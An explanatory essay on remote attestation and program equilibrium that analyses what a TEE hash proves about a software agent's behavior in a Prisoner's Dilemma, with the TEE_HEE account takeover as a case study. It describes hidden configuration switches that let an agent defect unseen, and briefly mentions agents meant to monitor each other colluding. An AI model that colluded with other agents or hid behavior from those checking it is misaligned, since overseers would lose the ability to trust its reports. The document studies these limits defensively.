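# Attested program identity and an agent's actual behavior in a game

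## What an attested hash says, and what a player needs to know

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about the software loaded on it, so that a distant party can check that software without access to the machine. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Organizations use attestation mainly to decide which machines to deal with. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference architecture for attestation, describes a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that releases a machine learning model only to devices that pass the check.

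Software agents that deal with one another on behalf of people or firms could also use attestation. Proving which program an agent runs does not prove how the agent will act. This difference matters most when each side can gain by betraying the other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The standard model of that situation is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). The table gives one player's payoffs, with their conventional letters. The other player's payoffs are symmetric.

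| | Counterpart plays C | Counterpart plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player plays D | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the counterpart does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Being certain that the counterpart will cooperate doesn't change this, because defecting still gets the player 5 instead of 3. Cooperating is the better choice when the counterpart's move depends on the player's own.

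Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how software can create that dependence. In his program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program can read the other and outputs its player's move. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare, a fact Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann. One program in this game, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if its own text equals the other player's text and otherwise defects. When both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 1.

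Neither player therefore gains by replacing its program, and a pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if no alternative p₁′ gives U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), where U₁ is player 1's payoff from running the two programs, and the same holds for player 2. Tennenholtz excludes loops so that every program halts. He also proves, more generally, that program equilibria can support any payoffs the players can reach by independent choices, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it. In the game above, that minimum is 1.

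Readable programs make cooperation stable but not inevitable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. It also calls it a strong assumption that each program receives the other's exact code. Attested agents don't meet that assumption, because an attested agent's counterpart receives only a hash of the program. They also differ from the model in what determines their moves. In Tennenholtz's game, the two programs' texts determine both moves, apart from any deliberate randomizing, whereas a working agent takes in much more than its counterpart's program.

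### From a loaded program to a signed quote

In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the agent is the Attester, the party that checks its evidence is the Verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the Relying Party. A player that does its own checking is both the Verifier and the Relying Party.

1. The operator, meaning the party that runs the agent, loads the program into the TEE.
2. The platform computes a hash of the code and initial data. A hash is a short digest that changes if a single byte of the original changes. This one is the measurement.
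3. The player picks an unpredictable number, the nonce, and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent passes the nonce to the platform, which returns a quote: a signed document that carries the measurement, the nonce and any other data the program chose to attach.
5. The player checks that the signing key leads back to a certificate of the chip maker or cloud provider, that the signature is valid, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
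6. The player compares the measurement with its reference value, the measurement it expects from the program it thinks it is facing.

Platforms differ in what they hash at step 2. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) compares the main ones. Intel's SGX hashes the initial memory pages of a protected program in the order they are loaded. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, hash the machine's initial state. Nitro Enclaves, the isolated environments in Amazon's cloud (AWS), have separate hashes for the image, the operating system kernel and the application.

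All of these describe a starting point. The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old quote, because a signature over a new number must have been made after the number was. It does not make the measurement more recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a platform may have produced the signed values long before it signed them. *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd, lists among the classic method's drawbacks that it covers only the initial loading of software. A player who receives a new quote for an agent launched in March therefore learns what the operator launched then, but not whether it has changed since.

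The fields of a quote indicate roughly what a counterpart can learn from it. Intel documents the following fields, among others, for a TDX virtual machine.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN, MRSEAM | Security version of the platform, and a hash of Intel's own TDX module |
| MRTD | The measurement: a 48-byte hash of the virtual machine's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers to which software can add further hashes while it runs |
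| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Identifiers, defined by software, for the configuration and the owner |
| TDATTRIBUTES | Flags, including a debug flag that opens the machine's private memory to the host |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes of the program's choosing, such as a nonce, a public key or a hash of a larger block |
| Signature | Covers the fields above |

The Nitro document is similar. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists its contents as a set of registers, a timestamp, a certificate, and optional fields for a nonce, a public key and user data. The public key is useful in a game because, if the agent attaches the key of the connection it is using, the player knows that the moves on that connection come from the attested program and not from another program running beside it.

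Two of these fields can mislead a hasty reader. The first is the debug flag. When it is set to 1, the host can access the machine's internal state, and Intel's documentation treats such a machine as untrusted. On Nitro, an enclave launched in debug mode instead reports registers made up entirely of zeros, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. The second field is the register PCR8, which holds a hash of the image's signing certificate. AWS recommends it because access rules built on it keep working when the image changes. For a player this is a weakness, because checking PCR8 alone identifies only the publisher, who may have signed a cooperative program last week and a different one today.

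Forged quotes and broken hardware are a separate subject, and every quote from here on is genuine.

### What the hash identifies, and for whom

A hash can't be reversed to recover the program, so it identifies code only for someone who already has the source, can build it, and gets the same hash. Imamura writes this as a composition of two functions, a build procedure that turns the source into an artifact and the platform's measurement function, which turns the artifact into a hash. The measurement is deterministic, but the build often isn't, because dependencies without fixed versions, timestamps, and file link order can all make two builds of the same source differ. The hash then doesn't match the reference value, even if everyone has been honest.

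The standard build tool for Nitro Enclaves generally has this defect. Imamura avoided it with Nix, a build system that pins every dependency by its hash, and had each of two small enclaves rebuild the other's image from source. The rebuild took just under seven seconds and produced the expected measurement. Rebuilding a realistic agent would take longer, because the rebuild covers everything the agent depends on.

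If the source is secret, a player can use the hash only to check that today's agent has the same measurement as yesterday's, or as the one that a business partner dealt with last month. That has some value, because a reputation can attach to a hash, but the reputation only records what the program did with other inputs and doesn't reveal the rule it followed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, states that an agent with proprietary code can show that something ran correctly, but that attestation alone cannot convince anyone that the code has a given property. To get around the secrecy, Imamura (2026) proposes in *Attestable Audit* that a second TEE run automated audits on the source and sign the verdicts together with the source's hash. The player then learns only about the properties that the audits tested.

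Open source with a reproducible build is the best case, but even then the hash does not predict the program's behavior. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, calls the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that a measurement identifies known-good code only if it can be traced to audited source. The player can use the hash to identify the right source code but must still work out what that code does, and Rice's theorem rules out any fully general method for doing so.

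### The move as a function

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe an attested computation as r = f(x, s): a public program f takes an input x and an optional secret s, and returns r. An agent in a game usually needs one more term, because it also consults services outside the TEE. Its move is then

a = f(x, s, e)

where

- f is the program, which the hash fixes;
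- x is the input: the counterpart's messages, program or quote, the rules of the game, and any random draws;
- s is secret or late-loaded data, such as a configuration file, a prompt or a key that the operator supplies after the measurement;
- e is whatever outside services answer, for instance a language model that the agent reaches over the network.

The hash does not fix x, s or e, and these three terms can largely determine the decision. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, f is a wrapper around a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs. The agent itself is the secret s, which the wrapper loads after the platform has taken the measurement, so that developers can keep their prompts private. The agent called GPT-5.1 over an external interface to write the replies, so the model's answers belong to e. The public code fixed which services the agent called and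 how, but could not fix their answers.

A much smaller program, the ten-line agent below, shows the consequence. In it, `enclave` stands for whatever library connects the agent to the platform and the network.

```python
import json
from enclave import receive, send, get_quote
config = json.loads(receive("operator"))
nonce = receive("counterpart")
send("counterpart", get_quote(nonce))
if config["stance"] == "friendly":
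    move = "C"
else:
    move = "D"
send("game", move)
```

Suppose the operator publishes this source and the build is reproducible. A counterpart reads all ten lines, rebuilds the program to obtain the reference value, sends a nonce and receives a valid quote with a matching measurement. The agent then cooperates if the operator's file contains the word "friendly" and defects if it contains anything else. The quote carries the same measurement in both cases, because the program reads the file on its third line, after the platform has computed the hash. If the developer had written the word into the source instead, the two versions would have had different hashes and the counterpart could have told them apart.

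This operator has hidden nothing, since the source shows that the move depends on a value from outside the program. A counterpart has to read the source, not just compare hashes, to learn that they should ask about that value.

### Three claims

People who rely on attestation tend to treat three claims as one. Each claim needs different evidence, and an attestation quote provides all the evidence needed for only the first.

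A valid signature, a fresh nonce and a matching reference value support the claim that the hardware loaded this code. The claim covers only the moment of launch.

The platform does not monitor what a program sends out, so the program itself must supply evidence that its code produced a given output. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, the program hashes its input and response together and places the result in the quote's custom data. Anyone with the input and response can recompute the hash. The scheme detected every simulated attack: 10 of 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 of 100 altered bytes in the attestation document, and 100 of 100 altered responses. The scheme works because the program f is public. Anyone reading the code can see that it attaches the true hash of what it did, whereas a secret program could attach any bytes it liked and the platform would sign them.

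In a one-shot game, this second claim tends to come at the wrong time, because evidence about an output exists only once there is an output, and players who move simultaneously have to choose before then. An agent that computed its move early and showed a signed C would do even worse, since a counterpart who has seen the C and knows it can't be changed earns 5 by defecting.

The claim "this code will cooperate with me" is a prediction about f at values of x, s and e that may not exist yet, and no field of the quote contains it. Even a program written for one purpose can fail at it. When Jin and colleagues tested the content filter Llama Guard 3, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, so a filter can be proven to have run and still have missed nearly half of what it was meant to catch. They warn developers against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. Birkholz and colleagues make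 a related distinction between trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, and trust, a choice one makes about it. A quote is evidence about the other system's trustworthiness, but the player still has to decide whether to trust it.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the third claim also needs a condition, because an agent that cooperates with everyone gives its counterpart a reason to defect. The player needs to know that f(x, s, e) is C when x shows that the counterpart will cooperate and D when x shows that it will not, for every s the operator can load and every e an outside service can return.

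## How sure a player must be before cooperating pays

Nobody can check f(x, s, e) for every file an operator might load and every answer an outside service might return, so a player must decide how much doubt to accept. Because defecting is advantageous whenever it goes unnoticed, the acceptable amount depends on both what the player can learn about the agent and what the agent can learn about the player.

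The philosopher David Gauthier called players transparent when others can see their intentions completely. People are not transparent, but they can often predict one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls them at least "translucent". An attested agent is translucent in an unusual way, because the other player can identify one part of it exactly and may know nothing about the rest.

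### Beliefs in place of source code

Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to players who know only something about each other. The players still choose from a finite set of programs, Σ, but a program no longer receives the other program's text. It receives a belief, which is a list of the programs it might be facing with a probability for each. A transparency map, τ, produces this belief. When the opponent submits program π, player i's program receives τᵢ(π). The two moves are

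a₁ = run(π₁ ‖ τ₁(π₂)) and a₂ = run(π₂ ‖ τ₂(π₁)),

where run(π ‖ μ) is the move that π makes on receiving the belief μ. A map that puts probability 1 on the true program gives back Tennenholtz's game. A map that returns the same belief whatever the opponent submits reveals nothing, and choosing a program then amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

A quote falls between these extremes. For the ten-line agent to fit the model, "program" has to mean everything on the agent's side that determines its move. The same code then counts as two different programs, depending on whether the operator's file contains "friendly" or "hostile". Both have the same measurement, so a counterpart that receives a valid quote forms the same belief whichever one it faces.

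An equilibrium still means that neither player can gain by replacing its program, given the transparency map. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection, already an equilibrium when programs can read each other, remains one under every such map.

### Deviations that nobody can see

An undetectable deviation is a change in what an agent does that leaves everything its counterpart can observe unchanged. In the formal definition, player i has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every move x, there is a program ρ in Σ that meets two conditions:

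1. τ₋ᵢ(ρ) = τ₋ᵢ(π). The opponent, written −i, receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
2. run(ρ ‖ μ) = x. On receiving μ, the program ρ plays x.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. "Pure" means nobody randomizes, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection.

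Suppose π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium and play a₁ and a₂, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the ordinary game. Player 1 can replace π₁ with a program that plays x and looks the same to player 2. Player 2's program receives the same input, so it still plays a₂. In equilibrium no replacement can raise player 1's payoff, so a₁ must be as good a reply to a₂ as x is. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, two programs that always play their moves from a Nash equilibrium are in equilibrium under any map.

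Even if only player 1 can deviate undetected, player 1's move in any pure equilibrium is still a best reply to player 2's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough to prevent cooperation, however transparent player 2 is. Player 1 defects, and player 2 defects too, because cooperating would give it a payoff of 0 and always defecting guarantees at least 1.

A real agent may not meet the full definition, which requires a hidden substitute for every program and every input. But the proof uses only one substitution, so a single hidden switch is enough to keep a given cooperative pair from being an equilibrium. Suppose two firms run agents that each cooperate with any counterpart showing the expected measurement, provided their own operator's file contains the word "friendly". Both files contain it, and each firm earns 3. If one firm changes the word in its own file, its agent defects but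 its measurement stays the same. The other agent still cooperates, and the firm that made the change earns 5. Black-box tests can't rule out such a switch, because an agent can behave differently on any input it can tell apart from a test.

### Two probabilities and a threshold

Many deviations are neither certain to show nor certain to stay hidden. The calculation below does not come from the literature. It uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table at the start and two probabilities:

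- q is the chance that an agent with this hash cooperates with a player who passes its check.
- d is the chance that the agent would notice if the player's own program defected.

A player who cooperates earns 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which comes to 3q on average. A player who defects earns 5 if the agent would have cooperated and fails to notice, which has probability q(1 − d), and earns 1 otherwise. The average is 1 + 4q(1 − d). Cooperating pays at least as well when

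3q ≥ 1 + 4q(1 − d), that is, when d ≥ (1 + q) / (4q).

| q | Average payoff from cooperating | Smallest d at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Below q = 1/3 no value of d is high enough, because always defecting secures 1 and cooperating brings less.

The condition is equivalent to 4qd ≥ 1 + q. The left side is the expected loss from being noticed, because the player gets 1 instead of 5 whenever an agent that would have cooperated detects the defection. The right side is the expected gain from defecting if the agent's move stayed the same, where the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

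Even a player who is certain of the agent (q = 1) should defect if d is below one half. The agent's quote affects only q, while d depends on evidence about the player's own program. If the player runs unattested software and has no other evidence to offer, d is close to 0 and the player does better by defecting. A builder who foresees this should make the agent defect against such players. One-way attestation therefore gives neither side a reason to cooperate in a one-shot game. If a deviation is undetectable, d is exactly 0 and the condition for cooperating fails for every q.

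Others have derived thresholds of this form for human players. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains r by suing and loses p if it is sued. Each firm believes that its decision will leak with probability ε and that the other firm will sue if it learns of a planned suit. Neither sues if pε > r. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, add doubt about whether the other player would have cooperated in the first place. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. In the letters used above, they find that cooperating is rational exactly when qdb ≥ c. They use this result to explain why people cooperate in laboratory experiments, so q and d only have to be what a player believes. Someone deciding whether to trust an attested agent also needs those beliefs to be accurate.

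The smallest sufficient d also depends on how bad it is to cooperate with a defector. Suppose that doing so left the player with −100 instead of 0. The smallest sufficient d would then be (101 − 99q) / (4q). This is still 0.50 at q = 1, but it rises to 0.76 at q = 0.99, and no d is enough once q falls below about 0.98. A player therefore can't use a figure such as "90% reliable" to decide whether to cooperate unless it also knows its payoff if the other player defects.

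### What the threshold assumes

The calculation covers a single-round game with no reputation to protect. It assumes that an agent always defects if it notices a defection and otherwise treats the player as a cooperator. It also assumes that a cooperative player always passes the check. If the check wrongly rejects such a player with probability f, the threshold becomes (1 + q + 3qf) / (4q). At q = 1, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.575.

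False alarms are likely where agents judge each other by reading. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies as short documents and had a language model apply each one to every other. In each pairing, one player decided whether to share an endowment with the other or keep all of it. A language model can recognize a cooperative strategy in many wordings, where a comparison of texts would fail, but it sometimes misreads one. With an endowment of 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a strategy loses about five times as much when another player misreads it as when it misreads another player.

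Another assumption is that the agent acts on what it notices. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) recounts Bagwell's 1995 argument about players who move first and rely on others to see what they did. If the second player observes the first move with even a small error, it may attribute any surprising signal to error and ignore it. The first player then gains nothing by committing early. Van Damme and Hurkens replied that this result depends too heavily on equilibria in which players don't randomize. The builder of an attested program can avoid the problem differently, by writing the response to a failed check into the code, where the program cannot reconsider it. This works only if the measurement covers that part of the code and nothing outside it can override the response.

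The assumption that q is fixed is the most likely to fail. An agent that cooperated in 95 of its last 100 games has a q of about 0.95 only if its operator changes nothing. An operator with a hidden switch can set it to "friendly" for a hundred small deals and then change it for a large one, and in that game q is 0. The same inequality applies to the operator, except that d is now the chance that the player's program detects the switch.

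### A program that acts on a belief

A program that receives a belief needs a rule for turning it into a move. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its counterpart cooperates with it. Their version, TauDupocBot, works through the programs in its belief:

1. For each candidate program, it searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the candidate cooperates when certain that it is facing TauDupocBot.
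2. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it finds a proof.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least α, and otherwise defects.

The caution parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the minimum value for q. Solving the earlier inequality for q gives q ≥ 1 / (4d − 1), so a builder who expects d to be 0.75 could set α to 0.5, and one who expects 0.9 could lower it to about 0.39.

No opponent can defect against DupocBot while DupocBot cooperates, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the program it is actually facing will cooperate, and its proof system proves only true statements. TauDupocBot's proofs are just as reliable, but they are about the programs in its belief, and the real opponent may not be one of those it has proved cooperative. Suppose a hash leaves a probability of 0.8 on a cooperative version of an agent and 0.2 on a hostile one. With α at 0.8, TauDupocBot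 cooperates with both, and the hostile version earns 5. With α at 0.9, it is safe from the hostile version but also defects against the cooperative one. Even an opponent that TauDupocBot has proved cooperative may defect, because the proof covers only what the opponent does when it is certain of facing TauDupocBot, and in the game the opponent also has only a belief.

### How much transparency the experiments needed

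Duclaux and colleagues computed how cooperation changes with transparency in a library of eight programs. Two of the programs always make the same move. Four run their opponent against fixed test programs and respond to the results. The last two, DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, search for proofs. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. All eight use the same threshold rule as TauDupocBot to act on their beliefs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

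The transparency maps gave more probability to programs that resembled the true one. For "behavioral" maps, the distance between two programs was the number of opponents against which they made different moves. For "syntactic" maps, it was the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger. To compare the two kinds of map, the researchers measured transparency as

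t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N,

where N is the number of programs, B is the opponent's program, drawn at random with equal chances, and H(B | S) is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, that remains after the signal S. With eight programs the uncertainty starts at 3 bits, so t = 0.5 means that the signal removes 1.5 of them.

The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. At each combination they listed every equilibrium. They also simulated replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become a larger share of the population. The table shows the lowest t at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

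| Caution α | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioral signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Populations below the thresholds ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency. In those ranges they kept cycling among four programs, and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even at full transparency, but all 1,000 populations simulated there ended in full cooperation.

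More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly. The thresholds are specific to these eight programs and these payoffs, so they should not be read as targets for attested agents. The measure t counts how much a signal reveals about the opponent's identity, and a signal can reveal a great deal without showing whether the opponent will cooperate. Suppose eight programs form four pairs, and the two programs in each pair share a hash but make opposite moves on every input. The hash removes 2 of the 3 bits, so t is 0.67. In the experiments, that was enough for full cooperation at α = 0.9 with behavioral signals. In this example, both players can deviate without being detected, so only mutual defection survives. With 1,024 programs in 512 such pairs, t reaches 0.9 and the outcome is the same. The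 eight programs in the experiments all behaved differently, so replacing one with another always shifted the opponent's belief a little.

A little information about the opponent can be enough for cooperation if it is the right information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study players whose programs see only a number that measures how different they are from each other. They prove that a signal with two values, 0 and 1, can support every cooperative outcome that fully readable programs can. In their construction, the signal is 0 if the opponent submitted exactly the expected policy (its full rule from inputs to moves) and 1 otherwise. A hash check also has two results, so it carries enough information if the hash covers everything that determines the move.

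Cooperation can survive even when the signal is noisy, because a player who moves toward defection makes the opponent more likely to defect too. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose 1, both always cooperate and get 3. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 on average. But the gap also increases the observed difference, so the other program defects 10% of the time and the first player loses 0.3 on average. The first player ends up with 2.9 instead of 3.

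### When more transparency does not help

Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that cooperation always grows with transparency. A more informative map lets programs notice more deviations, but it also changes their inputs and so may change what they do. An outcome that is stable under one map may therefore disappear under a more informative one. In the researchers' own computations, for example, the outcomes of two of DupocBot's pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, and the thresholds in the table assume one answer. Under the other answer, at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, vanish as transparency rises, and return when it is high. The researchers don't regard the cooperation they measure as good in itself. They are concerned that AI agents that are supposed to check one another might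 collude instead.

Openness can also harm a player more than cooperation benefits it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also find the army's weak point, which the rival could then attack, so the country refuses and the war takes place. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals its private information only to counterparts that have committed to the agreed behavior, and punishes the others without revealing anything. They prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be under punishment. An attested agent could do the same by disclosing its configuration only after the counterpart's program has passed the agent's check.

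## Listing the parts of the agent that the hash does not cover

A hash check can support cooperation if the measurement covers everything that determines the move, but for an agent built on a language model it rarely does. Such an agent combines a program, a model, written instructions, stored memories and outside services, often from different suppliers. The attested boundary separates the parts that the measurement covers from the rest. A player has to identify this boundary separately for each agent, because it can be very different for two agents on the same hardware.

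*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model (its weights), of an agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and of a workload (the running process or container). They write that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content". Someone can change an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without touching the model or the container.

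### Nine components and who can change them

The table describes a typical agent whose own code runs in a TEE.

| Component | In the measurement? | Who can change it | Where a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop, the program that gathers inputs, calls the model and sends the move | Yes | The operator, by launching another build | In the measurement, compared with a rebuild from source |
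| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Only if it is in the image or a measured file | Whoever supplies the text | In the measurement, or nowhere if the source loads the prompt later |
| Model weights | Only if the model runs in the TEE and measured code checks their hash | Whoever hosts the model | In a hash of the weights file |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model | Only if they have a hash of their own | Whoever supplies them, often the operator | In that separate hash |
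| Memory store | No | The agent, people who send it messages, and whoever controls the storage | In a protected log, if the source keeps one |
| Tools | The code that calls them, but not the services | Each tool's provider | Nowhere; the source shows only which tools the agent may call |
| Remote model service | No | The service and any intermediary | Nowhere; the source shows only the address and the model requested |
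| Credentials | Rarely | Anyone with a copy or the power to reset them | In the quote's custom data, if the program attaches a public key or account name |
| Update path | Only the version loaded at launch | Whoever can restart the agent or send it new code | In a new measurement, unless the running program downloads the update itself |

According to *AgenTEE* (2026), which presents a design for running agents confidentially on edge devices, developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write, and the prompt also sets the conditions for using tools. An operator who can replace it may be able to reverse the agent's move without changing the loop's code.

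For each component, a player needs to know whether changing it would alter the quote and whether they can read its contents. Changing the ten-line agent's configuration file would not alter the quote. A secret file that the measurement covers is less dangerous. The counterpart can't read it, but the operator can't change it unnoticed, so a record of past cooperation at least comes from an agent using the same file.

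It also matters who can change the component. If the operator can, they may be able to use it as a hidden switch. If only an outside company with no stake in the game can, the player has a reason to lower q, the chance that the agent cooperates, but not to expect a deliberate betrayal.

### TEE_HEE: an agent with its own account

In October 2024, developers from Nous Research and a group called Teleport launched TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on the social network X every 30 minutes and held its own cryptocurrency wallet. They wanted to prove that no human was choosing its posts. Someone playing a game with an agent would need the same proof, though TEE_HEE was not built to play games.

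The agent loop, a memory database and the account credentials were inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The language model was outside that machine, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The developers stated that they were trusting OpenRouter to run those requests faithfully.

Phala, the company behind the framework that ran TEE_HEE, decodes the quote in its walk-through *truth of AI Agent*. The register RTMR3 combines hashes of the root filesystem, a certificate and a configuration file. The configuration file identifies the program's container image by hash and also holds the startup arguments and environment variables. Some of those variables were secret access keys, so the developers could not publish the file.

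Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about data without revealing the data. The proof shows that a file with the measured hash contains the line naming the published image. It has to refer to the measured hash because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out, a proof about some code does not show that the agent one is dealing with runs that code. The proof reveals only that one line. A reader could learn from the source which settings the program used, but not the values set in the hidden lines. The operator could not change those values without changing the hash.

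A register's name does not reliably indicate what the register covers. *Dstack* (2025), a later paper on the same framework, assigns the kernel to RTMR1 and the root filesystem to RTMR2. In the TEE_HEE quote that Phala prints, both registers contain only zeros, which means no software had added a hash to them. Nous Research invited readers to rebuild the measurement from public code, but according to Phala the base image was not yet fully reproducible. Readers could still download and inspect the published image.

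### How the program took over the account

The developers had created the account, so they had to show that they could no longer use it. They gave the program the passwords for the X account and for an email account at Cock.li, a provider they chose because it allows accounts with no recovery options. The program then did the following, using a browser inside the virtual machine:

1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that it had just generated.
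2. It logged in to X and changed that password too.
3. It linked the X account to the email account, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It obtained an access token that let it post without the browser.

Right after resetting the password, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the custom data. The published code requests this quote only at that point, so a valid quote with that name is evidence that the takeover happened. Builders of other agents can use the same method to prove that their program completed a particular step. The takeover locked out the developers, but it could not lock out X or Cock.li, which ran the accounts and were outside the attested boundary.

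The exclusion was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program printed the credentials to a log so that the developers could recover the account or hand it to another agent. Phala dates the launch to October 29, 2024, so from November 5 a person could have written the posts. The quote from launch day would still have passed every signature check. It contained the account's name instead of a nonce from the reader, and TDX quotes have no timestamp, so a reader could not have dated it from its contents. The time limit appeared only in the source code and the developers' announcement. Nous Research describes an alternative in which the agent signs each post with a key generated inside the TEE. The signatures would identify the program's posts even after someone else gained access to the account, as long as the key stayed secret.

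The developers could not log in to the virtual machine, but could switch off the one computer it ran on. In a game, an operator with this power can withhold a move but cannot forge one. The players therefore need to agree in advance how to count a missing move. Otherwise, an operator who expects the agent to cooperate can cut the power and claim a technical fault.

Suppose someone had played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with TEE_HEE during its first week, and the account had posted "C". The partner could have concluded that the move came from the measured program and not from its developers, but could not have known which model chose it or whether the agent would have chosen D against a defector. Before the post appeared, the partner would have had little basis for predicting the move, because the hash did not cover the model that made the decision. There is no evidence that OpenRouter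 interfered, and it had no obvious reason to. The same design would be much less reassuring if the operator also owned the model service.

### A certified connection does not identify the model

An agent normally reaches an outside service over TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. The service presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. If the attested code refuses every other server, a counterpart who reads the code can be confident that the answers came from that domain. But the certificate doesn't show which model the service runs, what instructions it adds to the prompt or what settings it uses to generate the answers.

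The agent names a model in its request, but a relay (a service that forwards requests to models run by others) can rewrite the prompt, change the settings and choose a different model (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*). The client sees only the reply, and the relay could also have written any model name that appears in it.

Substitution appears to happen in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical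 questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers treat a failed test as evidence of substitution, not proof. These figures don't apply to TEE_HEE's supplier, OpenRouter, which the study excludes from its definition of shadow APIs because it discloses its routing.

A similar substitute is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several detection methods, mostly against quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save money.

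| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on the models' text | Between 48.7% and 51.65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | Answers gave at most the family and developer; questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Statistical test on samples of text | No better than chance when the substitute wrote 20% of the answers |
| Exact comparison, with randomness turned off | Outputs from different providers never matched a local copy of the same model |
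| Comparing the probabilities the model gives each word | The strongest signal, but it needs a reference copy of the model and data that many services withhold |

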